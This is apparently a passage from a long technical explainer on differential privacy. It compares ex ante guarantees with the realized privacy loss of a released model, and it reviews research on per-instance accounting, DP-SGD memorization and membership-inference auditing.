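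Concentrated differential privacy gives useful limits on belief at larger values of ε. Kifer and colleagues consider the chance that an output makes Jessie's true record more than e^ε times as probable as it would be without her data. If the observer's prior is right, the formula in ρ that limits the privacy loss also limits this chance. For the clinic's count, an increase by a factor of more than 20 is practically impossible under this limit.

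For the 2020 census redistricting data, where ρ = 2.63, the formula allows a factor above 148 with probability up to 59 percent. Kifer and colleagues acknowledge that such limits do not look strong, but they show stronger ones for narrower questions, such as which census block within a known area someone lives in.

Their probabilistically bounded variant has an equally direct meaning for an observer who knows everyone else's record. For him the two comparisons are the same, because he would learn nothing new from an output computed without Jessie's record. If his prior about her is right, the probability is at most δ that an output makes her true record more than e^ε times as probable to him as it was before. For the clinic at ε = 1, that probability is at most 9 percent.

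### Tests instead of beliefs

Kifer and colleagues also describe the guarantee without a prior, as a limit on a statistical test. The observer decides in advance which outputs will lead him to declare that the data is D rather than D′. His false alarm rate is the chance that he declares D when the data is D′, and his power is the chance that he declares D when the data is D.

Under pure differential privacy, his power is at most e^ε times his false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the limit is 2.7 percent at ε = 1, 7.4 percent at ε = 2 and 55 percent at ε = 4. A positive δ adds δ to the limit. The limits hold even if he does not know the other records, as long as his beliefs about them do not depend on whether the person's record is the one in D or the one in D′.

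The probabilistically bounded variant can also be read as a statement about tests. If a rule leads an observer to declare D more than e^ε times as often when the data is D as when it is D′, then the observer declares D with probability at most δ when the data is D.

False alarm rate and power measure how often an observer's rule will work across all the outputs the procedure could produce, and he can calculate them before the release. His posterior depends on the output that was released. These rates and the posterior usually agree well enough, but they can disagree when the output shows that an unusual draw has occurred.

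### A published coin

A woman answers a sensitive yes-or-no question by randomized response, the coin-flip technique from the survey. For any ε, she can satisfy pure ε-differential privacy by reporting the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. Suppose the survey first chooses ε at random and publishes the choice. With probability 99 percent it uses ε = 0.1, and she reports the truth 52.5 percent of the time. With probability 1 percent it uses ε = 5, and she reports the truth 99.3 percent of the time.

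If her true answer is yes, there are four possible outcomes. The last column is for an observer who starts at 50 percent.

| Branch and report | Probability | Factor on the odds of yes | Observer's belief in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, reports yes | 52.0% | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| ε = 0.1, reports no | 47.0% | 0.90 | 47.5% |
| ε = 5, reports yes | 0.99% | 148 | 99.3% |
| ε = 5, reports no | 0.007% | 1/148 | 0.7% |

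The whole procedure satisfies (0.1, 0.01)-differential privacy. Only a truthful report in the ε = 5 branch has a privacy loss above 0.1, and it contributes 0.00993 − e^0.1 × 0.00007, or about 0.0099, to δ.

Before the survey, (0.1, 0.01) correctly describes her risk. After the survey announces the ε = 5 branch, her report can multiply the odds by 148, and it is unclear which number she should be given. She could say that the 1 percent case has already happened. The survey's designer could reply that his promise was about the procedure, and that the survey followed it.

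### Cox's two populations

Statisticians had this argument long before differential privacy existed. David Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, described an experiment in which a fair coin decides which of two normal populations a single observation comes from. The populations have the same unknown mean but very different spreads. The experimenter knows both spreads and which population the coin picked. Later writers usually replace the two populations with a crude and a precise measuring instrument.

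Suppose the crude instrument has a standard deviation of 10 and the precise one 0.1. The experimenter wants to test whether the mean is 0, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and hopes to detect a mean of 10. The natural test uses the 5 percent threshold for whichever instrument the coin picked, so she rejects 0 if the crude instrument reads above 16.4 or the precise one reads above 0.164.

Another test has more power. It rejects a mean of 0 for readings above 12.8 on the crude instrument and above 0.5 on the precise one. Its false alarm rate is 10 percent with the crude instrument and almost zero with the precise one, which averages to 5 percent. The precise instrument detects a mean of 10 under either test, so the lower threshold on the crude instrument raises the average power from 63 to 70 percent.

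Cox accepted the second test for someone who only wants a rule with good long-run properties, though he doubted that such a goal made sense here. If the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have", he wrote, the test is "surely no good". An experimenter who used it would treat a reading from the crude instrument as stronger evidence than it is, because the coin might have given her a better instrument. Cox recommended calculating probabilities only over observations like the one she made, which means conditioning on the result of the coin toss. That result is an example of what Ronald Fisher called an ancillary statistic, a quantity whose distribution does not depend on the unknown being studied.

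Confidence intervals raise the same difficulty. Suppose the experimenter reports her reading plus or minus 16.4 with the crude instrument, and plus or minus 0.5 with the precise one. The first interval contains the true mean in 90 percent of cases and the second in practically 100 percent, so the method as a whole is right 95 percent of the time. But anyone who knows that she used the crude instrument should have 90 percent confidence in the interval. The cases in which she used it form what statisticians call a relevant subset, a recognizable set of cases in which a method does consistently worse or better than its stated rate.

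In the survey, the published coin is ancillary because its odds are 99 to 1 whatever the woman's true answer is. The runs that use ε = 5 form a relevant subset, and she can see that her run is one of them. By Cox's reasoning, the 99 percent of runs that use ε = 0.1 no longer matter to her.

Cox also pointed out that methods based only on the likelihood ratio of the observed data avoid the problem, because the ratio is the same with or without conditioning. The privacy loss is the logarithm of this ratio. In the ε = 5 branch, the branch's 1 percent probability multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving a ratio of 148. An observer who uses Bayes' rule therefore conditions automatically. Only summaries that average over outputs, such as ε with δ or the power of a test, depend on whether one conditions.

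Nearly sixty years later, Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, still described some tension in using long-run frequencies to express uncertainty about one case, though they judged that confidence intervals have broadly worked. They wanted every method to be calibrated, meaning that it should not systematically mislead in repeated use. But they added that choosing the right set of repetitions often requires some conditioning.

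### Before consent and after release

The woman has to decide whether to take part before the survey picks a branch, so 1 percent is the right probability for the ε = 5 branch, and she can't use a number that depends on the outcome. The designer can calculate ε and δ from the procedure, without any data, so publishing them reveals nothing about anyone. The loss at a particular output depends on the records, so publishing it can reveal something about them.

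The ex ante guarantee also holds whatever people later do with the output, but a realized loss can grow. If a respondent goes through the original coin-flip survey twice and reports yes, then no, the two reports cancel and her loss is 0. But a reader who sees only the first report multiplies the odds that her true answer is yes by 3. The loss is then ln 3, which is still within the limit of ln 9 that pure differential privacy sets in advance for the two reports.

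These are good reasons to use the ex ante number when she decides whether to take part, but not after the survey has announced the ε = 5 branch. The observer will then multiply his odds by 148, so quoting (0.1, 0.01) would mislead her if she asked whether her answer is still private. The same problem arises when an agency publishes a 1 percent random sample of its records. Each person's guarantee is (0, 0.01) before the sample is drawn, but once it is published, anyone can look up whether a particular record is in it.

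She should therefore hear about both branches before she takes part, because the pair (0.1, 0.01) would fit a 1 percent chance of complete exposure equally well. Afterwards, the people running the survey should tell her the ε of the branch they used.

Pure differential privacy largely avoids the dispute because its limit applies to every output separately. The two-branch survey satisfies it with ε = 5, which holds both before and after the announcement. Gong and Meng show that if an observer already knows the output meets some condition, the rest of the output has a guarantee of at most 2ε for neighbors that both meet the condition. The bound doubles because the condition may have moved the odds by a factor of e^ε in one direction, and the rest of the output can reverse that and move them by e^ε in the other. This matters for a census, which must publish some totals exactly. Approximate differential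 privacy has no such limit, and conditioning can raise ε from 0.1 to 5 or, for the published sample, to infinity.

### What trained weights give away

A developer who releases a trained model rarely says which kind of run produced it. Suppose the survey does the same, keeping its coin secret and publishing only the woman's report. A reported yes is then 1.13 times as likely if her true answer is yes as if it is no. The procedure satisfies pure differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.12, and an observer who starts out 50 percent sure that her true answer is yes ends up at most 53 percent sure.

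If an observer believes every report, he is right 53 percent of the time, whether or not the coin is public. Announcing the coin's result only lets him know when to be confident, but that is enough to raise the pure ε from 0.12 to 5.

DP-SGD also depends on this kind of secrecy. Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for an example with 10,000 steps, each using a 1 percent sample of the data. If the developer also published a log of the examples in every batch, the log would show a typical person's record in about 100 batches. For that person, the exact formula for Gaussian noise that Kifer and colleagues give puts ε at about 13 at the same δ, if their clipped gradient has the maximum length each time.

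The weights contain no such log. To work out the privacy loss at the final weights, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the sequences of batches and noise that lead to them, once for D and once for D′. This is infeasible for a large network, so the observer cannot tell whether the loss was low or high. Reid and Cox write that the probabilities of a randomized design are a reasonable basis for interpretation only if the design that came up is not special in some relevant sense. As far as anyone can usually tell, a set of weights is not special in this sense.

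A model can still recite a passage that seems to appear in only one woman's record. Suppose the chance of this without her record is one in a billion. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, including her record can raise that chance to at most 7.5 in a billion. Anyone who sees this happen has more reason to suspect that the passage occurs elsewhere in the training data, or that the developer made a mistake in the code or the privacy accounting, than to believe that the run was unlucky.

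## Can the privacy loss of the released model be calculated and published?

A developer who holds both the training data and the released model could, in principle, calculate each person's privacy loss. Some simple models have an exact formula for it. For neural networks the calculation is infeasible, and researchers use numbers that fall somewhere between the ex ante guarantee and the loss of the released model. Publishing such a number can also reveal information about the training data, because the number depends on that data.

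### What each definition holds fixed

The standard ε has to cover every dataset, every person and, apart from an allowance of δ, every output. Other definitions fix some of these and take the worst case only over the rest.

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) fixes the dataset and the person, so the usual inequality only has to hold for that person and that dataset. *Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017) fixes the output instead, and defines its ex-post privacy loss as the largest loss at that output over all pairs of neighboring datasets. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (Redberg and Wang, 2021) fixes the dataset, the person and the output. Its ex-post per-instance loss is the absolute value of L(o) for that combination, with no worst case taken over any of the three.

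The clinic's noisy count shows how much these can differ. Suppose the study has 1,000 patients, none of whom carries the gene, and the published count is exactly 0.

| Definition | Fixed | Worst case over | Value for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | datasets, people, outputs | 2, with δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Per-instance | dataset, person | outputs | 2, with δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Ex-post | output | datasets, people | 250 |
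| Ex-post per-instance | dataset, person, output | nothing | 0.125 |

The 250 comes from a dataset in which almost every patient carries the gene. An output of 0 would be extremely improbable for that dataset, but still e^250 times more probable with 999 carriers than with 1,000. The ex-post loss depends only on the output, so it has to account for that dataset.

Fixing the dataset and the person does not give a smaller ε here, because one patient can change the count by 1 whatever the other records are. Wang makes this point about counts in general. In machine learning, one record's effect on the model varies greatly with the rest of the data, and Wang notes that an algorithm with ε = 10 could give people in a particular dataset a per-instance ε of 0.1.

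### Choosing the noise after seeing the accuracy

The ex-post loss is useful when the output shows how much noise the procedure used. In the survey with the published coin, the loss is 0.1 if the survey announces the ε = 0.1 branch and 5 if it announces the other branch.

A company may need a model whose error is below some limit, and want as much privacy as that limit allows. Theorems bound the error for a given ε, but these bounds are worst-case, so solving them for ε gives a value much larger than necessary. The company could instead train at a small ε, check the error, and try again at a larger ε until the model is good enough. The data determines when this search stops, so without a cap on the number of attempts, no ε fixed in advance covers the whole search. If each attempt has a guarantee of ε′ and the search stops after k attempts, the loss is at most kε′, but the company doesn't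 know k until the search ends.

Suppose the company tries ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, doubling up to 6.4, and the third model is good enough. With fresh noise each time, the three models cost 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the three accuracy checks cost extra. Ligett and colleagues reduce both costs:

- **Reusing the noise.** The program first generates the least noisy version, then makes each noisier version by adding more noise to the one before it. It releases them in the opposite order, noisiest first. Every earlier release is then a blurred copy of the latest one, so an observer who has the latest learns nothing more from the others, and the three models together cost 0.4.
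- **Checking accuracy once.** The program compares each model's error, with noise added, to a noisy threshold, and stops at the first model that passes. This costs a single ε, say 0.1, however many models fail. The price is that the checks become slightly less accurate as the list of models gets longer.

The ex-post loss is therefore at most 0.5. The ex ante guarantee is 6.5 because it has to cover a search that runs to the end of the list. The company can publish the 0.5 bound without further privacy loss, because the bound depends only on where the search stopped, which is already part of the output.

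The method works for pure differential privacy. With a positive δ, each model tested has its own probability of failure, and Ligett and colleagues warn that the sum of these probabilities can erase the gain. *Brownian Noise Reduction* (2022) later pursued the same goal starting from probabilistic differential privacy, and let the limit on the loss depend on the observed output.

### A formula for one model and one person

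Neither of these numbers is the privacy loss of the released model for a particular person. Redberg and Wang calculate that loss exactly for a method called objective perturbation, which adds noise to the function that training minimizes rather than to each training step.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimize an objective J(θ), the sum of the total error on the data and a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small. Objective perturbation draws a vector b of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and publishes the weights that minimize J(θ) + b·θ.

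The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the gradient of J at the published weights must equal −b. Anyone with the data and the model can therefore calculate exactly which noise the procedure drew. This requires a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) objective with a single minimum, so that b and θ correspond one to one.

The probability density of θ is then the density of the noise that produces it, times a factor for how much the map from b to θ stretches or squeezes space. Redberg and Wang calculate this for the dataset with a woman's record and again without it, and take the logarithm of the ratio. For models such as linear and logistic regression, the result is

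L = −ln(1 − hμ) + ‖v‖²/(2σ²) + b·v/σ².

The first term measures how much her record influences the fit. Statisticians call μ a leverage score, and it is high for people with unusual inputs; h is the curvature of her part of the error. The other two terms depend on v, the gradient of her error at the published weights, which is large when the model predicts her badly. The last term also depends on the noise drawn during the run.

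The smallest possible model has one weight, θ. Ninety people each give a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 50. The program chooses θ to minimize half the sum of squared errors plus 5θ² (so λ = 10) plus bθ, where b is random noise with standard deviation 4. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ = (50 − b)/100. The run draws b = 5, so the published model is θ = 0.45.

- **A woman who answered 0.** Her influence term is −ln(1 − 1/100) = 0.010, and v = 0.45. Her loss is 0.010 + 0.006 + 0.141 = 0.157.
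- **A man who answered 1.** Here v = −0.55, and his loss is 0.010 + 0.009 − 0.172 = −0.152. The model came out lower than expected, which is slight evidence that he was not in the data.
- **A man who answered 0.5.** The model predicts him almost perfectly, and his loss is −0.006.

Most of the woman's loss comes from the draw. If b had been 0, it would have been 0.018.

The balance between the terms can change in larger models. Redberg and Wang fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 synthetic points in two classes, then rotated the fitted boundary to imitate increasing noise. With little or no rotation, the points nearest the boundary had the highest privacy losses because they influenced its position most. With more rotation, the highest losses were for the points that the model got badly wrong.

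Redberg and Wang report that these losses are orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case ε. They also fitted a linear regression to wine-quality data. The algorithm has no finite worst-case ε in that case because nothing bounds the weights, but the formula still gave every record a finite loss. Both results apply to convex models. Small losses for the people in a dataset are consistent with a much larger ε, because ε also covers people whose presence would be much harder to hide.

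### How a realized loss gives away the data

Telling each person her privacy loss can undo the protection entirely, as Redberg and Wang show with the example of a noisy count.

Suppose the clinic publishes o = 0.1, with noise of standard deviation 2, and a woman who was not in the study asks for her realized loss. The clinic compares the true count Q with Q + 1, the count if she had been in the study as a carrier. Her loss is

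|o − Q − 0.5| / σ²,

which for Q = 0 is 0.4/4 = 0.1. She knows o, σ and now her loss, so she can solve for Q, and gets −0.4 ± 0.4. The candidates are 0 and −0.8, and only 0 is a whole number, so she has the true count.

This works for practically every draw. The two candidates add up to 2o − 1, so both can be whole numbers only if 2o is a whole number, which has probability zero with continuous noise. Rounding the loss gives little protection. If the clinic had told her only that her loss was 0.1 to one decimal place, she could still rule out every count except 0.

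Her own loss was tiny and she had nothing to fear from the release. But she endangers the patients, because an observer who knows 999 of their records can now work out the last one with certainty. Wang had warned that the developer should keep the per-instance loss as a confidential certificate, withheld even from the people who contributed the data.

### Publishing the loss safely

Redberg and Wang therefore publish a function instead of a list of losses. Anyone can enter her own record, whether or not it is in the data, and get an upper bound on her loss.

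Their formula depends on other people's data in only two places, the leverage score and the noise term. Both have bounds that use only public information. The penalty on the weights keeps the leverage score at or below ‖x‖²/λ, where x is her inputs. Gaussian noise is rarely more than a few standard deviations from zero, and a bound of 4.9 standard deviations fails with a probability of one in a million.

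In the example with 90 people, this function would give the woman who answered 0 a bound of 0.66, compared with a true loss of 0.157. The man who answered 0.5 would get a bound of 0.17, compared with a true loss of 0.006. The function causes no additional privacy loss, because it uses only the published model, the algorithm's settings and the person's own record. But its result is no longer a statement about the drawn model alone, because the bound on the noise term holds for all but one run in a million. The developer knows the exact value of b but cannot reveal whether this run was the exception.

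The developer can get tighter numbers by publishing noisy versions of the two quantities that depend on the data, though this causes some additional privacy loss. Redberg and Wang prove that, with high probability, the reported loss is then at least the true loss and at most 12 times the true loss plus an allowance for the added noise. A refined version brings the factor of 12 close to 1 when the dataset is large and varied enough.

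Redberg and Wang tested this on the records of 30,000 credit card clients, predicting who would default. With a total budget of ε = 1, they got clearly more accurate reports of each person's privacy loss by using 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for the two extra quantities. The model was less accurate because it got only a fifth of the budget it could have had. For linear and logistic regression, they generally recommend the bound that uses no extra budget.

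### Why deep networks are harder

The formula requires a one-to-one match between noise and model, but a neural network's objective has many minima, and many combinations of noise and batches in DP-SGD could lead to the same weights.

If the developer keeps a full log of training, he can still calculate the loss at each step. Suppose that a batch includes each person with probability p. He subtracts everyone else's clipped gradients from the noisy sum and calls the remainder r. If the woman was not in the batch, r is pure noise, and if she was, r is her clipped gradient v plus noise. Her loss at that step is

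ln(1 − p + p · exp((2r·v − ‖v‖²) / (2σ²))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With p = 1 percent and σ = 1, suppose she was in the batch and the noise fell two standard deviations in the direction of her gradient. If her gradient has length 1, her loss is 0.106. If it has length 0.1, her loss is 0.002.

Adding up these numbers gives her loss to an observer who sees every noisy sum and knows who else was in each batch. The loss to someone who sees only the final weights θ_T is a different quantity. Ignoring the random starting weights, the density of θ_T is

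∫ p(θ₁ | θ₀) · p(θ₂ | θ₁) ⋯ p(θ_T | θ_{T−1}) dθ₁ ⋯ dθ_{T−1},

an integral over every path that training could have taken to reach those weights. For a network with a million weights and 10,000 steps, it has ten billion variables.

The sum of the step losses cannot stand in for this number, even as an upper bound. The loss L at the final weights satisfies

exp(−L) = the average of exp(−L_path),

where L_path is the summed loss of a path, and the average is over all runs on D that end at those weights. Suppose only two paths lead there, equally often, with losses of 2 and −1. The average is (0.135 + 2.718)/2 = 1.43, so the loss at the final weights is −0.36. A developer whose run took the path with loss −1 would report too low a number, and one whose run took the other path would report far too high a number. The final loss never exceeds the average of the path losses, but one run shows only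 one path.

The ex ante guarantee carries over to the final model because discarding the intermediate models is a form of post-processing, but it may be pessimistic. In some settings, theorists have proved that publishing only the final model improves the guarantee considerably. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experimental evidence, which comes mostly from audits. An auditor plants an unusual record, trains with and without it, and measures how well an attack can tell the two cases apart, which gives a lower bound on the true ε. Even when the attacker sees only the final model, audits of DP-SGD have come close to the theoretical upper bound. Withholding the intermediate models therefore does not reliably improve privacy for the worst possible record.

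Modi and colleagues then added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious-looking examples during training. The provable ε stayed the same, but the lower bound from the audits fell to almost zero. They conclude that either the filtered algorithm is much more private than anyone can prove, or the audits are not good enough. Both bounds describe how the procedure behaves over many runs, so closing the gap between them would still not give the privacy loss of one model.

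### Individual accounting

The standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes that everyone's gradient has the maximum length C at every step, although many gradients are much shorter. In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), Yu, Kamath and colleagues replaced C with each person's actual gradient length in the observed run and calculated a separate ε for every training example.

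They did this for networks trained on standard sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the worst-case ε was 7.8. Individual values ranged from 1.0 to that limit, and about 35 percent of the images reached it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that networks learn more easily, only about 3 percent did. For a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, individual values ranged from 0.1 to 4.5.

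The images that were hardest to classify also had the weakest privacy. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44 percent higher than for cars, the class with the highest accuracy.

Calculating every gradient at every step would take too much computation, so Yu and colleagues measured the lengths of all the gradients only a few times per pass through the data and rounded them. The resulting estimates correlated almost perfectly with exact values for a sample of 1,000 images, but a person's true value can be somewhat higher than the estimate.

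Yu and colleagues argue that the developer can tell each person her own ε without further privacy loss. Unlike the woman's realized loss at the clinic, which depended on the true count, an individual ε depends on the sequence of models during training, the public settings and the person's own record. The accounting for DP-SGD already assumes that observers see the whole sequence. Publishing everyone's values would be unsafe, but the developer can publish summaries with a little noise. On MNIST, publishing a noisy median added 0.1 to ε and gave 0.436, when the true median was 0.431.

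It is harder to say what the individual ε bounds, because it bounds neither the realized loss nor the distribution of the loss over runs. In the earlier example of 100 training steps with noise of standard deviation 20, a woman whose gradients had length 1 had a loss with mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.5. If her gradients turned out to have length 0.5, individual accounting would use a loss with mean 0.031 and standard deviation 0.25. This calculation doesn't use the noise that the run drew, so her realized loss could still be well above what her individual ε suggests. The gradient lengths also come from this one run, and another run would have given different ones.

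Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) make the second half of this objection in *Gradients Look Alike*, writing that the guarantee of Yu and colleagues would hold only if the intermediate models were not random, but they are. A filter by Vitaly Feldman and Tijana Zrnic avoids the problem by changing the training. It tracks each person's accumulated privacy loss and stops using their record when the loss reaches a fixed limit. Everyone therefore gets the same ex ante guarantee, and people with small gradients take part in more steps.

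Thudi and colleagues prove a per-instance guarantee for unmodified DP-SGD. It applies to a fixed dataset and person and covers the distribution of training runs. The usual accounting adds up the largest privacy loss that any model could cause at each step. Their theorem replaces this maximum with an average over the models that training on this data tends to reach, weighted heavily toward those with high privacy loss. An intermediate model with a very high privacy loss therefore counts for less if training almost never reaches it.

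That average cannot be calculated exactly for a neural network, so it was estimated by training repeatedly. In experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, many images had much better guarantees than the worst case, some by more than a factor of ten, and correctly classified images had better guarantees on average. For some images, adding more noise to training did not always improve privacy, presumably because a less noisy run learns the image sooner, which shrinks the image's gradient.

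These estimates used 10 training runs, which is weak evidence about rare runs. Suppose a woman's gradient at some step has the maximum length in 1 run out of 100 and is tiny in the others. At the privacy level Thudi and colleagues mainly used (ε = 10), a rough calculation from their theorem puts her privacy loss for that step within a few percent of the worst case. Such runs should count heavily, as they do in the theorem, but a sample of 10 runs would include none of them about 90 percent of the time. Thudi and colleagues answer that a few runs are enough because the worst-case analysis limits what any run can contribute. Their estimates did vary little between runs, but that is reassuring only about typical runs.

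They also warn that a developer who acts on the results can lose the original guarantee. The original ε still holds if the developer trains as planned and doesn't disclose the individual guarantees. If the developer drops the most exposed people and trains again, the choice of whom to drop depends on the data, so the original analysis no longer covers the model. People who learn that their ε is high may also ask the developer to delete their records, which Yu and colleagues say can weaken the privacy of those who remain.

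## How different are models trained under the same guarantee or recipe?

For a large network, nobody can calculate the privacy loss of the one model that training produces. Researchers can still train many models and measure how much they differ in what they memorize or which requests they refuse. What those differences mean depends on what changed between the models.

Two models can differ because their developers chose different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. These models come from different procedures, M₁(D) and M₂(D), even if both have the same ε. Two models can also come from one procedure applied to different datasets, M(D₁) and M(D₂), or be two draws from the same M(D).

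A developer who deploys a model has already fixed its settings and training data, so only the random draw in training was left to chance. A wide spread among models trained with different settings or datasets is therefore weak evidence about how lucky or unlucky that draw was.

### One ε, many settings

Hu and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune language models, which means continuing to train a finished model on new, in this case sensitive, text. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 33,000 emails from the company Enron. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on profiles of invented authors from a dataset called TOFU.

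For each ε between 1 and 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and recalculated the noise for each combination to keep (ε, δ) the same. They dropped any model that achieved less than 90 percent of the best improvement on held-out text, because a model could look private only because it had learned nothing.

In the TOFU experiments, the secrets were the genres of 52 authors. Hu and colleagues asked a model ten times what genre an author writes in, and counted the secret as revealed if at least one answer gave the right genre. By this measure, the original Llama-2-7b, which had never seen the authors' profiles, revealed 13.5 percent of the secrets. After fine-tuning without privacy protection, it revealed all of them.

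On a version of TOFU that contains every entry in four wordings, some private Llama-2-7b models revealed more than 80 percent of the secrets at ε = 8, and others revealed hardly any. Each result is an average over three training runs with different seeds, so the gap comes almost entirely from the settings.

Both kinds of model satisfy the guarantee. At ε = 8, an output can be almost 3,000 times as probable with a record in the training data as without it, so the guarantee can't rule out much when the original model already guesses 13.5 percent of the secrets. The guarantee also protected only single entries, while an author's genre appeared in an average of 3.65 of his 20 entries before the rewording. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but argue that it matters less in a study of how models differ.

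Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates all led to more memorization, and the learning rate had the strongest effect. These are also the changes that published advice recommends for improving accuracy at a fixed ε. A developer who tunes for accuracy alone therefore tends to pick settings that memorize more. (The tuning itself also costs some privacy, which Hu and colleagues did not include in ε.)

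Hu and colleagues conclude that ε cannot certify a model trained with DP-SGD. When a clinic adds noise to a single count, a smaller ε always means more noise and less risk. But with DP-SGD, many combinations of noise and settings share one ε, and their risks differ. Suppose a regulator tests a model with ε = 4, finds that it reveals very little, and recommends ε ≤ 4 to everyone. Another company could train at ε = 3 with a higher learning rate and get a model that reveals more. To recommend a safe ε, the regulator would have to test a wide range of settings or use a theoretical bound that covers them all. Hu and colleagues note that such bounds usually don't exist for the memorization measures they used.

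This argument is strongest at large ε, where the guarantee leaves a lot of room below its limit. The spread between settings shrank as ε fell. A small ε that protects everything a person contributed would still limit every setting.

Among models with the same ε, the training settings help predict which will memorize less. Hu and colleagues turned this pattern into simple rules. For example, if two models processed the same total number of examples at the same learning rate, the one trained with larger batches and fewer steps should memorize less, because extra steps add more memorization than larger batches do. The rules did much better than guessing in most of their experiments. Using them to pick one model from many also led to less memorization, on average, than the usual practice of picking the most accurate one. But the rules only rank settings and don't limit how much a model reveals.

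Audits were a poorer guide to memorization. Hu and colleagues audited GPT-2 models to estimate a lower bound on each one's actual ε. The estimates varied with the settings, but their correlation with memorization was only −0.13. They tended to be higher for models that predicted held-out text more accurately, and that accuracy had almost no relationship with memorization. The audits may be too weak, or the true ε of the final weights may be unrelated to how many secrets a model repeats.

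### Seeds against settings

Hu and colleagues also measured how much results vary between training runs with the same settings, using GPT-2 models trained three or four times at each setting.

Here they measured memorization with a compression ratio. For each of 13 secrets from the Enron emails, a search program looked for the shortest prompt that made the model produce the secret. If a 16-token prompt produces a 32-token secret, the ratio is 2. A model's score is its average ratio over the 13 secrets, and a higher score means more memorization. The table gives the standard deviation of this score, first across seeds at the same setting and then across settings.

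| Model and what varies | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, seeds | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, settings | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 large, seeds | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 large, settings | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Hu and colleagues describe the effect of the seeds as much smaller than the effect of the settings. Measured in standard deviations, it is about half as large in most cases and equally large for the small model at ε = 1. Variances add, so squaring the standard deviations shows how much each source contributes. At ε = 8, the seeds account for 18 percent of the total variance for the small model and 22 percent for the large one.

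The random seed could matter more for a particular person than these figures suggest, because each score averages over 13 secrets. One run might memorize Alice's phone number but not Bob's, and the next might memorize Bob's but not Alice's, and both would get the same score. With three or four runs per setting, we also learn almost nothing about rare bad outcomes.

All of these runs started from the same pretrained weights. The seeds changed only the fine-tuning, so the figures don't include any difference that a second pretraining run would have made.

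### One record in many datasets

Auditors often measure privacy risk with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In one strong version, the likelihood ratio attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without. The attacker then measures how well each model predicts the record and checks which group the released model resembles more.

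To measure the risk for one record, auditors usually draw many datasets from a large pool, add the record to half of them, train a model on each, and count how often an attack correctly guesses whether the record was included. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) object in *Lost in the Averages* that this averages the record's risk over datasets the developer never used. The risk can differ between datasets because a record that stands out in one may be ordinary in another.

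Suppose a 95-year-old woman is the only person over 90 in one of every five datasets an auditor might draw, and the other four include several people over 90. The attack has an AUC of 0.9 when she is alone and 0.55 when she isn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its average AUC for her is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62. If she is alone in the developer's dataset, 0.62 badly understates her risk.

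Guépin and colleagues therefore kept the dataset fixed. They trained half of the models on that dataset, each with different random initial weights. For the other half, they replaced the record being tested with a randomly chosen one. They called a record high-risk if the attack scored above 0.8, then counted how many of these the usual method would have classed as low-risk.

The main experiment used 1,000 records from Adult, a standard table of personal data that includes salaries, and the program Synthpop to generate artificial records that resemble them. The usual method missed 94 percent of the high-risk records. The two methods' scores differed by more than 0.1 for 15 percent of all records, and by at most 0.26.

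The share of missed records was 67 to 94 percent for the synthetic data generators, 40 percent for an image classifier trained on 10,000 photographs, and 100 percent for a small network trained on 2,000 records from Adult. Guépin and colleagues suspect that small datasets are especially affected, because an outlier in one large sample is more likely to be an outlier in another. They did not have the computing power to test this fully.

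These high shares are partly a result of averaging. If a record's usual score is the mean of its scores in different datasets, usual scores must vary less from record to record than the scores in one dataset do, so few records will have a usual score above a high threshold. Guépin and colleagues prove that in this case the correlation between the usual scores and the scores in one dataset should equal the ratio of their standard deviations. For Synthpop on Adult the correlation was 0.65 and the ratio 0.63, and they were similarly close in the other experiments.

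The dataset matters even more if the attacker knows most of it. When Guépin and colleagues gave the attacker every record except the one in question, the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.79 with the dataset fixed. The same kind of knowledge raised it only from 0.60 to 0.64 with the usual method. They concede that such an attacker may be unrealistic, although differential privacy is designed to protect against one.

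### Why the draw is still averaged

Guépin and colleagues kept the initial weights random so that they could measure an attack's success rate. A single guess that Alice's record was in one model's training data is either right or wrong, so an auditor has to repeat the attack on different models to get a rate. With the dataset fixed, those models can differ only in the random draw. The risk the researchers measure for a specific dataset is therefore still an average over draws, like the per-instance guarantees, which also fix the dataset and the person.

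One model can give stronger or weaker evidence about whether Alice's record was in its training data, even though a guess is only right or wrong. The privacy loss at the released output is one measure of that strength. The likelihood ratio attack estimates something similar from the model's score on Alice's record, by comparing how probable that score is among models trained with her record and among models trained without it. The attacker can only learn these probabilities by training other models, so even a statement about one model depends on knowing what other training runs produce.

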